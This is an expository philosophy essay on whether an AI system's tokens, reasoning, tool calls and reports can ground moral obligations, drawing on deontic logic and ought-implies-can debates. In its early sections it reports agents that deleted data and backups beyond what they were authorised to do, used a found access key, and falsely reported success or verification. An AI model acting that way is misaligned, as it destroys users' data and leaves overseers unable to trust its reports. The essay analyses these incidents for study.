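# Which outputs of an AI system can ground obligations about its conduct

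## What an AI system produces and what an obligation is

An obligation is something that morality requires of a particular agent, such as keeping a promise or leaving other people's property alone. Adult humans have obligations, and most people would say that thermostats have none. AI systems are harder to classify. They write reports, refuse requests, run commands and alter records, and people readily judge the results good or bad. Saying that the system itself ought to have done something else is a further claim. Many moral philosophers hold that such a claim can be true only of an agent with the right sort of control over what it does, but philosophers disagree about which sort that is.

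Suppose that a company gives an AI assistant access to its customer database and asks it to tidy up. The instructions are to remove duplicates and test entries but to keep every closed account, because the auditors will want to see them. The assistant deletes 4,000 closed accounts along with the duplicates. It then reports that the clean-up is finished and that all closed accounts are still in place. (The verbs "delete" and "report" settle nothing here: people also say that a lawnmower cut down the tulips.)

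The word "output" can cover anything a system produces that somebody can assess. In the database case there are at least five outputs:

- Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. All the text below consists of them.
- A reasoning trace, the text that a model writes for itself before its answer or action. Here it contains the remark that accounts without recent activity look like clutter.
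- A tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that makes other software do something. Here it is a command to delete every account with no activity since 2022.
- The report to the user, which is false.
- The lost data, an effect in the world that remains after the text has stopped.

Real systems have produced both halves of this case, though on separate occasions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, describes two incidents from the company's internal use. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When GPT-5.6 Sol did not find their names where it looked, it substituted three other machines without asking and removed working files from them, possibly including work that nobody had saved elsewhere. In the other, the same model described an equation in a research draft as computed and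 verified, although the script had only inserted the known answer. According to the summary, the model "knew" that this was untrue. An automated monitor wrote the summaries, so the word reflects the monitor's interpretation and is weak evidence about what the model knew.

A bad deletion can also come with a truthful report. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts how the law professor William Baude asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes, though he later recovered the files. The reasoning trace can also differ from the action and the final report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* summarises an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in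 which a model raised in its reasoning trace the question of whether spending somebody else's test currency was ethical, dismissed it, and spent the currency. Its final report left out where the funds had come from. A judgment about one output therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

### How a model produces text and tool calls

A language model is a mathematical function whose basic task is to compute the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

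Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, go through the computation for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The software first chops the input into tokens, so that "Elephants don't play" becomes five of them, and turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that also encodes its position. These lists then pass through 96 processing blocks. In each block an "attention" step computes how much the tokens matter to one another, and a small neural network transforms the result further. At the end, every one of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary has a score. The system sets aside all but the highest scorers and converts their scores z into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

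pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, affects how often unlikely tokens appear. If only two tokens were left, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27% at T = 1, and about 88% and 12% at T = 0.5.

The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to spinning a roulette wheel with segments of different sizes. The software appends the token to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until it picks a token that signals the end. In their account, only the growing text carries over from one step to the next. A reasoning trace therefore has a practical role, because its contents become part of the input to the tool call that follows. Companies have published little about their later models, but Barandiaran and Almendros judge the architecture to be fundamentally the same.

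The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A command of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, appears word for word in only about 74% of runs. The same model with the same instructions may therefore delete the closed accounts on Monday and leave them alone on Tuesday, unless the operator has switched the randomness off. It helps to distinguish a particular output from the system's policy, which is its disposition to produce each possible output with a certain probability in each situation. A company can run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy, with its own text, is an instance, and all instances of the model share its policy.

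None of this would affect a database without further software. A separate program checks the model's text for a tool call in the agreed format, executes it, and adds the result to the text as new input. How much harm a command can do depends heavily on that program and the permissions people have given it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that by default runs its commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they have no network access and can edit files only in the current project. Users can allow commands to run outside the sandbox.

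PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had weaker barriers. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider Railway. The same tokens would have destroyed nothing important in a sandbox. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is based largely on posts by the founder, Jer Crane, who complained that Railway's setup had allowed the deletion without confirmation. Railway later said it had restored the data.

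A tool call returns its result as text, and the wording of that text strongly affects what an agent reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that when tools fail, agents assert a value they do not have, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, but report the failure honestly when the input states it plainly. Instructions also affect the report. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models faced tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and 22.8% of their responses under an ordinary prompt falsely claimed success. A simple instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a structured rule for reporting evidence reduced it to 0.8%.

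These experiments differ in one respect from the database case, in which the tool worked but did the wrong thing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, comes closer by comparing what customer-service agents claimed with what the database showed. The agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%), or about 6% of all 9,876 runs. They did so in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Because only one domain allowed such checking, the comparison cannot show that it caused the difference. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases.

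### How training sets the probabilities

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine the scores. Millière and Buckner divide training into two stages. In pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next token throughout a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

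Much of posttraining uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring attempts contained. OpenAI reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deletion, when they came across edits a user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them.

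This kind of training changes how likely a behavior is but doesn't rule it out. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a test that deliberately puts a user's changes in the model's way. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them intact, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and the smallest model in the family scored 0.73. When the score also required completing the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Because the test is adversarial, these figures don't show how often such models overwrite data in everyday work. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that lose data.

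Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that the assistant only predicts tokens and so cannot have done anything to the database. Posttraining optimises a model for more than prediction, and in any case a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. Their point rebuts a quick argument against agency, but it does not show that a language model is an agent, which remains an open question.

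### Agents, obligations and blame

An agent is something that does things, and an action is what an agent does. A woman acts when she raises her arm, but not when it jerks in a spasm. Software companies use "agent" more loosely, for any model that runs with tools, which doesn't settle whether the model is an agent in the philosophical sense. Barandiaran and Almendros use a stricter definition and deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because such models do not generate their own goals or norms. Other accounts of agency require less, and the choice of account affects which of the five outputs could be actions.

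An agent has an obligation when morality requires it to do something or to refrain from it. This takes more than the fact that a different outcome would have been better. It would have been better if the closed accounts had survived, but that would be equally true if a power surge, which has no obligations, had wiped the disk. Control is an agent's power over whether and how it does something; theories differ on whether this means being able to choose at will, responding to reasons, or something else. Here, an agent is responsible for what it did when others may fairly hold it to account, for instance by blaming it or demanding that it make amends.

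A person can violate an obligation without deserving blame. Suppose an archivist has a duty to preserve a box of letters, but she shreds it because a colleague has swapped the labels and she has no reason to suspect it. She has violated her duty, but nobody could reasonably blame her. Some philosophers think obligations depend on the evidence a person has, and they would say she did nothing wrong. They can still accept that other wrongdoing is blameless, perhaps when a man betrays a confidence under a threat that almost nobody could have withstood.

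Bad events can also occur without any wrongdoing. A driver with no history of illness has a seizure, and his car hits and terribly injures a cyclist. His foot's movement on the pedal helped cause the injury, but pressing the pedal was not something he did. He broke no obligation, and if the car was sound and the road well built, neither did anyone else. If his doctor had told him the week before not to drive, he would have done wrong by setting out.

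The database case could resemble either of these, or it could be an ordinary wrong with no excuse. Which outputs the system itself can have obligations about is a separate question from which outputs ground obligations only for others, such as the developers who trained the model and the company that connected it to the database. The same output can ground obligations for both, just as a bank clerk must not falsify the accounts and the bank must still audit them. The answers may also differ between a single token and a false report.

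An apology from an AI system does not settle whether its outputs can ground obligations. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. Live Science points out that AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. A confession is produced the same way as their other outputs, so whether it can ground an obligation is also in question.

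People's part in such events is easier to identify. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and wrongly told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not undo the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without touching the code. People could have taken those measures before the deletion, whatever one concludes about the agent.

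## Saying an output ought to be different and saying an agent ought to act differently

The 4,000 closed accounts ought to still be in the database, regardless of what removed them. "The assistant ought to have kept them" can mean the same thing, but it can also mean that keeping them was up to the assistant and that it failed. An evaluative ought is a claim that it would be better if something were so, regardless of who or what brings it about. A directive ought is a claim that a particular agent is to do something. When a directive ought is moral, what the agent is to do is an obligation.

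Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, drew much the same line in the 1960s between what ought to be and what somebody ought to do. A clock ought to chime on the hour, but it can't follow an instruction to do so. Sellars held that if the clock ought to chime then, other things being equal, somebody ought to make sure that it does. He applied this to learning a language. A small child's words can be right or wrong before the child can follow any rule, and the adults, who know the rules, ought to train the child accordingly. A language model and its developers can be compared to the child and the adults, but the comparison leaves open whether a model ever becomes somebody who can follow the rules, as the child does.

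Broome, in *Williams on Ought*, describes the difference as one of ownership. The ought in "Alison ought to get a sun hat" intuitively belongs to Alison, but the ought in "Alex ought to get a severe punishment" does not belong to Alex, who has failed at nothing if the court is lenient. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar alone does not show who, if anyone, owns an ought. Owned oughts are not quite the same as directive ones. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, notes that Broome does not treat control over one's action as essential to owning an ought.

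Even an owned ought may not be an obligation. In *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*, Broome imagines a guest at a cheese tasting who hears that she ought to try a cheese because she would love it, and ought not to because of her health. She can still ask what she ought to do, all things considered. Broome takes this final ought to be the central one because a rational person who believes that she ought, in this sense, to do something, and that it is up to her whether she does, intends to do it. But he objects to calling this ought an "obligation", since obligation is a moral or legal matter and nobody is obliged to order the food she likes. Similarly, even if an AI system ought to use the faster of two search commands, it would violate no obligation by using the slower one.

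### Whether the word has two meanings

Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, argues that "ought" is ambiguous. His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance and now has kidney disease. Larry deserves some luck, so in one sense he ought to win the lottery. But if he asks a friend for advice, "You ought to win the lottery" is no answer. Schroeder lists five marks of the directive ought, which he calls deliberative. It bears directly on advice, settles the question of what to do, makes the agent accountable for not doing it, implies that the agent can do it, and is closely related to obligation. The sense in which Larry ought to win the lottery has none of these marks.

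Part of Schroeder's evidence is grammatical. "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" are equivalent, but "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill" are not, because wanting relates a particular person to something. "Ought" can behave like "seem" or like "want." If two film characters would suit each other perfectly but never meet, a viewer might say that Bill ought to kiss Lucy or that Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill, and mean the same thing. As advice to Bill, only "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" works. Similarly, a meeting can seem to start at noon but cannot want to. "The meeting ought to start at noon" can be true, but only in the evaluative sense, because a meeting isn't something we hold accountable.

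The two oughts also seem to follow different rules of inference. Schroeder borrows a case from Broome in which Father Murphy ought to baptise Colleen, because that is his job, but Colleen ought to have the holier Father O'Grady do it. Both directives can be true even though they can't both be satisfied, whereas it is hard to believe that two incompatible things both ought to be the case. The two oughts differ over side effects too. Suppose it ought to be that a pilot drops a bomb that destroys an ammunition factory, because that will end a war soonest, and the bomb will unavoidably destroy a school as well. Schroeder finds it plausible that it then ought to be that the pilot drops a bomb that destroys the school. But nobody should advise the pilot to destroy the school. He should accept its destruction as a consequence of his action without aiming at it.

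Broome and Ralph Wedgwood hold that the directive ought relates an agent to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Schroeder objects that it would then make sense to ask whether you ought that I exercise daily. He cannot understand this question unless it means that you ought to get me to exercise, which is something for you to do. He concludes that the directive ought relates an agent to an action over which the agent has a certain kind of control. He uses "action" broadly, to include believing something or being saddened by the news. In symbols, the evaluative ought has the form O(p), where p is a proposition, and the directive ought has the form O(S, φ), where S is an agent and φ is an action.

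Finlay and Snedegar, in *One Ought Too Many*, agree that such sentences have two readings but think that O(p) is enough for both. On their theory, a speaker who uses "ought" always compares a proposition with alternatives that the context supplies. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" may mean that it is better for Bill to kiss her than for Tom or Jack to, or that it is better for Bill to kiss her than to shake her hand or say goodnight. Bill can choose only among the options in the second comparison, so only that reading can guide him. Finlay and Snedegar hold that a directive reading always requires alternatives the agent can choose between, though they allow that it may require more.

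Finlay and Snedegar explain the grammatical evidence by how people talk. "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" is longer than it needs to be, so a speaker who adds "by Bill" draws attention to who does the kissing, and the listener thinks of Tom and Jack as the alternatives. In the right setting the directive reading should come back, and they think it does. The host of a dating show who is about to reveal which contestant must kiss Lucy can announce that she "ought to be kissed by… Bill!" Schroeder's theory rules that reading out. The example is suggestive but not decisive, because the host may be announcing how the evening ought to go and leaving Bill to work out his part in it. Finlay and Snedegar also argue that their account is simpler, because words like "must" and "may" plausibly have the same two readings, and Schroeder would have to treat them all as ambiguous.

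The distinction holds whichever side is right. Finlay and Snedegar themselves write that a state of affairs being best does not directly imply anything about how any agent has most reason to act.

### "The model ought not to have said that"

In the database case, the assistant told the user that all closed accounts were still in place. If someone responds that the model ought not to have said that, the remark could mean two things on Schroeder's theory. It could mean that it ought to have been the case that the model did not say it, which is true if the world would have been better without the false report. It could also mean that the thing for the model to do was not to say it, which could be true only if the model, unlike a meeting, is the kind of thing a directive can apply to.

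On Finlay and Snedegar's theory, "ought" has the same meaning in both cases, and the difference lies in what the speaker compares the false report with. The alternatives might be that the report had been true or that the software had blocked it. The remark can be directive only if the model itself was able to choose the alternatives; otherwise it can only be evaluative. Both theories therefore require similar facts about the model, which English grammar cannot establish.

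The past tense adds a complication, because nobody can now choose what they said in the past. Finlay and Snedegar suggest that a backward-looking ought may keep a version of the directive marks if it would have been relevant to advice and deliberation at the time. Telling the model "Don't tell the user the accounts are safe" might well have changed its report. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a simple instruction to be transparent made false claims of success much rarer. But such an effect doesn't show that the instruction was advice, because turning a dial also changes what a heater does. An instruction counts as advice only if the recipient can take it as bearing on what to do.

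Sometimes the remark is a directive to somebody else. Finlay and Snedegar discuss the philosopher Matthew Chrisman's example "Rump roast ought to cook slowly", which is advice for the cook. Likewise, an engineer who reads the database log and tells her colleagues that the model ought not to say such things may be telling them to retrain it. Developers can have duties of that kind whether or not the model has any.

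### Horty's gambling example

Perhaps a directive ought is just an evaluative ought about what an agent does. Taken as advice, "Larry ought to win the lottery" would then mean that it ought to be that Larry brings about his own win. This is false because Larry can't make himself win. Philosophers have developed this idea in "stit" logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that".

In this logic, time branches at each moment into several possible histories, and an agent's choice narrows them. An agent α sees to it that a proposition A is true, written [α cstit: A], when A holds in every history the choice leaves open. (The "c" is for Brian Chellas, whose version it resembles.) Each history has a value, and in simple cases O A is true when A holds in all the best histories.

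Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, from a course on these logics, applies this proposal to Albert, who is competing for a medal. The outcome is worth 8 if he does his best and wins, 5 if he does his best but doesn't win, and 2 if he does less than his best. Albert wins in the best history, so O w is true, where w means that he wins. But none of his choices guarantees a win, so O[α cstit: w] is false. O[α cstit: o], where o means that he does his best, is true. So far the proposal gives sensible answers.

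John Horty, a philosopher and logician, found a case in which what ought to be so does not settle what an agent ought to do. An agent has $5 and may bet it. If she bets, she ends up with either $10 or nothing, and she can't influence which. If she declines, she keeps the $5.

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | She bets and wins | 10 |
| h₂ | She bets and loses | 0 |
| h₃ | She declines | 5 |

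Let G mean that she bets. In h₁, the best history, she bets, and betting is entirely her own doing. So it ought to be that she sees to it that she bets:

O[α cstit: G] is true.

Yet it would be strange to tell her on these grounds that she ought to bet, since betting could also leave her with nothing. In *Agency and deontic logic* (2001), Horty rejects the common assumption that directive oughts are just evaluative oughts about an agent's actions. His alternative, already set out in *Agency and obligation* (1996), compares the agent's choices rather than single histories.

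*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) defines what an agent ought to do by comparing the agent's available choices. One choice is at least as good as another if every history it leaves open is worth at least as much as every history the other leaves open. It is better than the other if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. A choice is optimal if no available choice is better. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every optimal choice guarantees A.

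Betting leaves open 10 and 0, and declining leaves only 5. Betting is not at least as good as declining, because 0 is less than 5, and declining is not at least as good as betting, because 5 is less than 10. Both choices are therefore optimal, and only one of them guarantees G:

⊙[α cstit: G] is false.

The formula for declining, ⊙[α cstit: ¬G], is false too, so the agent may do either.

This method does not use probabilities. If the agent knew that her chance of winning was p, the bet would be worth 10p on average, and a gambler who cared only about the average would bet whenever p was above one half. Under the evaluative formula, however, the best history is the one in which she bets and wins, even if p is 1%.

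The same structure can arise in the database case. Suppose the assistant cannot tell whether a batch of records is test data. Deleting the batch will leave either a tidy database (10) or a gap in the audit (0), while leaving it alone and asking the user is safe but slow (5). In the best history the assistant deletes the batch and is right, but that hardly shows that it ought to delete without asking.

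Horty's own rule needs further refinement when the agent does not know something that is already settled. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss one of Horty's puzzles, in which a coin lies on a table, hidden from the agent. She may bet on heads, bet on tails or decline, with the same payoffs as before. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads is certain to yield 10, and likewise for tails. So the rule implies that she ought to bet whichever way the coin lies, and she can know this without knowing which bet to make. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add a subjective ought, which compares choices across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Either bet is better than declining if it matches the coin and worse if it doesn't. She therefore has no subjective duty to bet, which is the more useful verdict for advice.

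Horty's directive ought keeps a rule that Broome objects to in older logics. If an agent ought to do A, and ought not to do A without doing B, the rule implies that the agent ought to do B. In Broome's counterexample, you may be obliged to visit your mother-in-law, and not to visit her without telling her you are coming, but if you are not going to visit, it may not be true that you ought to tell her you are. Similarly, perhaps an AI assistant ought to restore the accounts, and ought not to restore them without telling the user that it is doing so. If it is not going to restore them, telling the user that it is would only add another false report. Broome admits that such counterexamples are open to question, and a defender of the rule could insist that the assistant ought to do both. Even so, it is risky to take one duty from a set and apply it to a system that is not going to fulfil the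 rest.

### Oughts of function

A heart ought to pump blood, and a calculator ought to show 4 when somebody enters 2 + 2. Smith (2018) explains in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge* how such oughts can come from plain facts. A heart is by definition an organ whose function is to pump an adequate supply of blood around the body. A doctor can therefore rank hearts by how well they do this, call the bad ones defective, and say what a heart is supposed to do, all in descriptive terms.

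Having a function does not give a heart obligations. A failing heart does not wrong its owner, and a calculator that gives a wrong answer needs repair. An object's function can also be immoral. A thumbscrew ought to hurt, in the sense that one that doesn't hurt works badly.

Smith wants to go beyond claims about what hearts ought to do. He defines an agent as anything with the capacity to know the world it lives in and to satisfy its desires in that world, and he argues that some claims about what we ought to do follow from our being agents. If he is right, functional oughts and directive oughts are not entirely separate, and an AI system that met his definition might be subject to both. But the system would need to have knowledge and desires, not just be useful for answering questions.

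The norms of correctness for a model's answers are in one respect more than oughts of function, because whether an answer is correct depends on what the words mean and how the world is, not on what the model is for. Suppose a language model that has only been pretrained is given the transcript of a quiz in which one contestant gets everything wrong. It does well to continue with that contestant naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. An assistant that gives a tourist the same answer does badly. The answer is incorrect in both cases, because the capital is Canberra. But a misprint in an almanac is incorrect in the same way, and an almanac has no duties, so an incorrect output is not enough to show that the system that produced it had a duty to answer differently.

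If the model were a speaker, it would also be subject to directives for speakers, such as rules against lying or asserting things without evidence. A person who tells a tourist that Australia's capital is Sydney vouches for that claim, and if she knows it is false, she has lied. There may be directives for belief as well, since Schroeder's broad notion of action allows that somebody ought to believe something. Whether either kind applies to a model depends on whether it asserts or believes anything and has the right sort of control over doing so, and the incorrectness of its answer cannot show that it meets these conditions.

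### From a bad output to a violated obligation

People often move from "this output is bad" to "the system violated an obligation". As it stands the step is invalid, because the premise can be true and the conclusion false, as when a power surge prints a false balance on somebody's bank statement. Four further premises would close the gap:

1. The system is an agent of a kind to which directive oughts can apply.
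2. Producing the output was something the system did, and not merely something that happened inside it or by means of it.
3. The system had another option, in whatever sense "ought implies can" requires.
4. Morality required the system to take another option.

The second and fourth premises are enough to entail the conclusion. The argument includes the others because the fourth could not be true without them, at least if directive oughts apply only to agents and imply "can".

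The badness of the output can support the fourth premise, but establishing it takes a moral principle, for instance that an agent must not give people false information they will rely on when it could easily avoid doing so. The principle must allow exceptions. If a receptionist gives a violent man a false address for his former wife, he will rely on it, but most people would think she did right. A specification can't take the place of a moral principle. If a company specifies that its assistant must never mention a competitor, an assistant that mentions one has malfunctioned by the company's standard but hasn't wronged anybody.

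If a human contractor had deleted the closed accounts against instructions and then knowingly told the client they were safe, all four premises would normally be easy to establish. The facts of the database case establish that the assistant's deletion and report were bad, but each of the four premises still needs its own argument.

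## Ought implies can: what counts as an option

An assistant that gave its user a false report violated an obligation only if it had another option. This premise comes from the old principle that "ought implies can". Nobody has an obligation to be in two cities at once, or to post today a letter that burned yesterday. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), who argue against the principle in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, state it as the claim that an agent can perform every act that it ought to perform. They list Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the philosophers who accept it. But "can" has more than one sense. A pianist on a desert island can play the piano in the sense that she has the skill, but not in the sense that she has a piano to play.

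### Vranas's argument for the principle

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a more exact version of the principle. He argues that it is a conceptual truth that an agent who has an obligation at a given time to do something also has, at that time, the ability and the opportunity to do it. This applies even to an obligation that a stronger one outweighs, but the obligation must be objective, meaning that it depends on the facts and not on what the agent believes. Yishai Cohen explains that this matters because a person may have good grounds for believing, wrongly, that she can do something, and she could then have a subjective obligation that she is unable to fulfil.

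Ability in Vranas's sense consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how to play chess lacks the ability to play it, even if she could physically make legal moves by chance. But a player may have the ability to beat an opponent who usually beats her, because success need not be likely. Reluctance doesn't remove an ability either. A woman who can't bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to reach into it. An opportunity is a situation that lets an agent use her ability, such as a game with that opponent. An agent can gain or lose both abilities and opportunities over time. In the morning, a man may be able to keep an evening appointment, but after he misses his noon flight, he no longer is.

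The argument has three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of hers.
3. If something is a potential action of an agent, she can do it.

These premises entail the principle. Vranas defines an agent's potential actions as the ones she can perform, so the last premise is true by definition, and few people would deny that obligations come with reasons. The argument therefore depends mainly on the link between reasons and potential actions. Vranas argues that reasons for action should be reasons for potential actions, just as reasons for belief are reasons for potential beliefs. He admits that this premise may be more controversial than the principle. A possible counterexample is a paralysed man beside a pond in which a girl is drowning. Her danger seems to give him a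 reason to pull her out, and his paralysis seems only to stop him from acting on it. Vranas would have to reply that her danger gives him a reason to shout for help, and gives a reason to pull her out only to people who can. Someone who doubts the principle will probably doubt that reply too, so the argument mainly shows where the disagreement lies.

### The man who missed his appointment

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the best-known counterexample to "ought implies can" in 1984. A man promises to meet someone at six o'clock. At five he goes to a film instead, knowing that the cinema is too far away for him to get to the meeting on time. By half past five he can't keep the appointment. If the principle is true, it is no longer the case that he ought to keep it, and he seems to have escaped the obligation by making himself unable to fulfil it. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded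 that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, because there is usually no point in telling people to do what they can't.

Vranas discusses a similar case, a student who goes to the movies instead of writing a paper that is due at 9 a.m. He points out that everyone must accept that the obligation expires at some time, since at 9:01 nobody has an obligation to hand in a paper by 9:00. The dispute is whether it expires at the deadline or as soon as the student becomes unable to meet it.

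Vranas defends the earlier time mainly with another example. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 a.m., but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please her almost as much. You clearly ought to buy it and give it to her by 9:00. If your original obligation were still in force, you would now be obliged to give her both copies, and you aren't, so the original obligation has already expired. This is persuasive, although an opponent might say that the promise still binds you and that the second copy is just the best remaining way of honouring it.

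An obligation's expiry does not excuse an earlier failure to meet it. The man in the cinema did wrong when he bought his ticket, because he could still have kept his promise then, and he now owes an apology. The database case works the same way, if the assistant can have obligations at all. Once it has deleted the closed accounts and no copy exists, it can no longer be obligated to keep them. But the deletion may still have been wrong, and the assistant may now be obligated to tell the user what happened.

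### What people say about impossible obligations

If the principle is true because of what "ought" and "can" mean, ordinary speakers should find it odd to say that people ought to do things they can't. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments that tested this. In one, 80 people read about Walter, who had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but couldn't, because of a serious car accident in one version and clinical depression in the other. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% of those who read about the depression.

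Later experiments ruled out the possibility that participants were thinking of the time before the accident, when Walter could still drive. Ninety-five percent thought that a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth ought to save a drowning girl, even though he was unable to. The figure was the same when no human could have swum fast enough to reach her. Participants also weren't calling everything an obligation. When Buckwalter and Turri asked about a man with suddenly paralysed legs, 78% said that he had a moral obligation he couldn't fulfil, but 74% of those asked about the law said that he had no legal obligation. Judgments of blame followed ability closely. When asked whether Walter was blameworthy for leaving Brown at the airport after the accident, 97% said that he was unable to go and not to blame.

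In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), Chituc and colleagues found that most participants judged that a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only when he was to blame for being unable. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the study, accepts that many people find this unfair. "I think that's the way morality is," he says in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016). These results don't fit well with Buckwalter and Turri's, where most participants still called Walter obligated even though he was hardly to blame for his car accident.

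The wording of the answers probably explains the discrepancy. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that people chose "obligated, but not able" because it summarised the story, in which Walter first made a promise and then had an accident. They gave the same story to 123 people with three sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When that answer was reordered as "not able, but obligated", 47.5% chose it. When the answers were "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% chose the first.

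In a follow-up, Kurthy and colleagues asked 31 people who had chosen the original answer whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation after he became unable to fulfil it. Twenty-three said no. In another story, about a playground worker with sudden paralysis, 84% denied the obligation when the answers contained neither "because" nor "even if", compared with 88% when they did. This suggests that, although the word "because" may have nudged some people towards the principle, it doesn't explain most of the denials.

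These studies badly weaken Buckwalter and Turri's case, but they do less damage to Chituc and colleagues' result, because Walter and the playground worker were not at fault. A defender of the principle needs a different explanation for the man in the cinema, who was. Vranas suggests one when he discusses feelings. Telling a woman that she ought to feel grateful, he says, may be a way of blaming her for not having learned to. Similarly, saying that the man "ought to be here by now" may be a way of blaming him for what he did at five o'clock, rather than a claim that he has an obligation at six. In any case, surveys can show how people use a word, but not that they are right about morality.

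The principle may also hold for one kind of ought but not another. In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, Southwood applies this idea to things that people can't bring themselves to do. Bill, for example, is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the road, although he would succeed if he tried. Southwood proposes that the ought we use in deciding what to do is limited to what is feasible in this sense, while the ought we use in holding people to account is not. Whether or not he is right about Bill, the principle is most plausible for directive oughts, because someone who is working out what to do has no use for an act that she can't perform.

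### Four accounts of what an agent can do

Philosophers call the things an agent can do, in the sense that matters here, her options. Portmore (2015), in *Maximalism and Rational Control*, compares several accounts of options and tests them on odd cases. One account, which he calls schedulism, counts an act as an option if the agent would perform it by following some schedule of intentions, each of which she could form at the scheduled time. Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman have defended versions of schedulism.

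Portmore objects to schedulism with the case of Saru, a five-year-old boy playing with a computer keyboard. Millions of lives depend on his sending the National Institutes of Health an email that explains how to cure cancer. The email would take about ten thousand keystrokes, and Saru could make every one of them. If he intended to press Shift and T, he would press them. He could then intend to press H, and so on to the end. Schedulism therefore implies that curing cancer is one of his options, and presumably that he ought to do it. This is absurd, because no intention he could form now would lead to the finished email. Saru also lacks the ability to cure cancer in Vranas's sense, because he doesn't have the necessary knowledge.

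Schedulism is more attractive in cases where people know what to do. Portmore imagines that he will hit the snooze button at 5 a.m. tomorrow whatever he does or intends tonight. According to schedulism, he has the option tonight of exercising at 5 a.m. Portmore denies this, because nothing he can do tonight will affect whether he gets up. His verdict seems a little lenient, since the only obstacle is his own laziness. One could reject schedulism in Saru's case and still accept something like it in this one.

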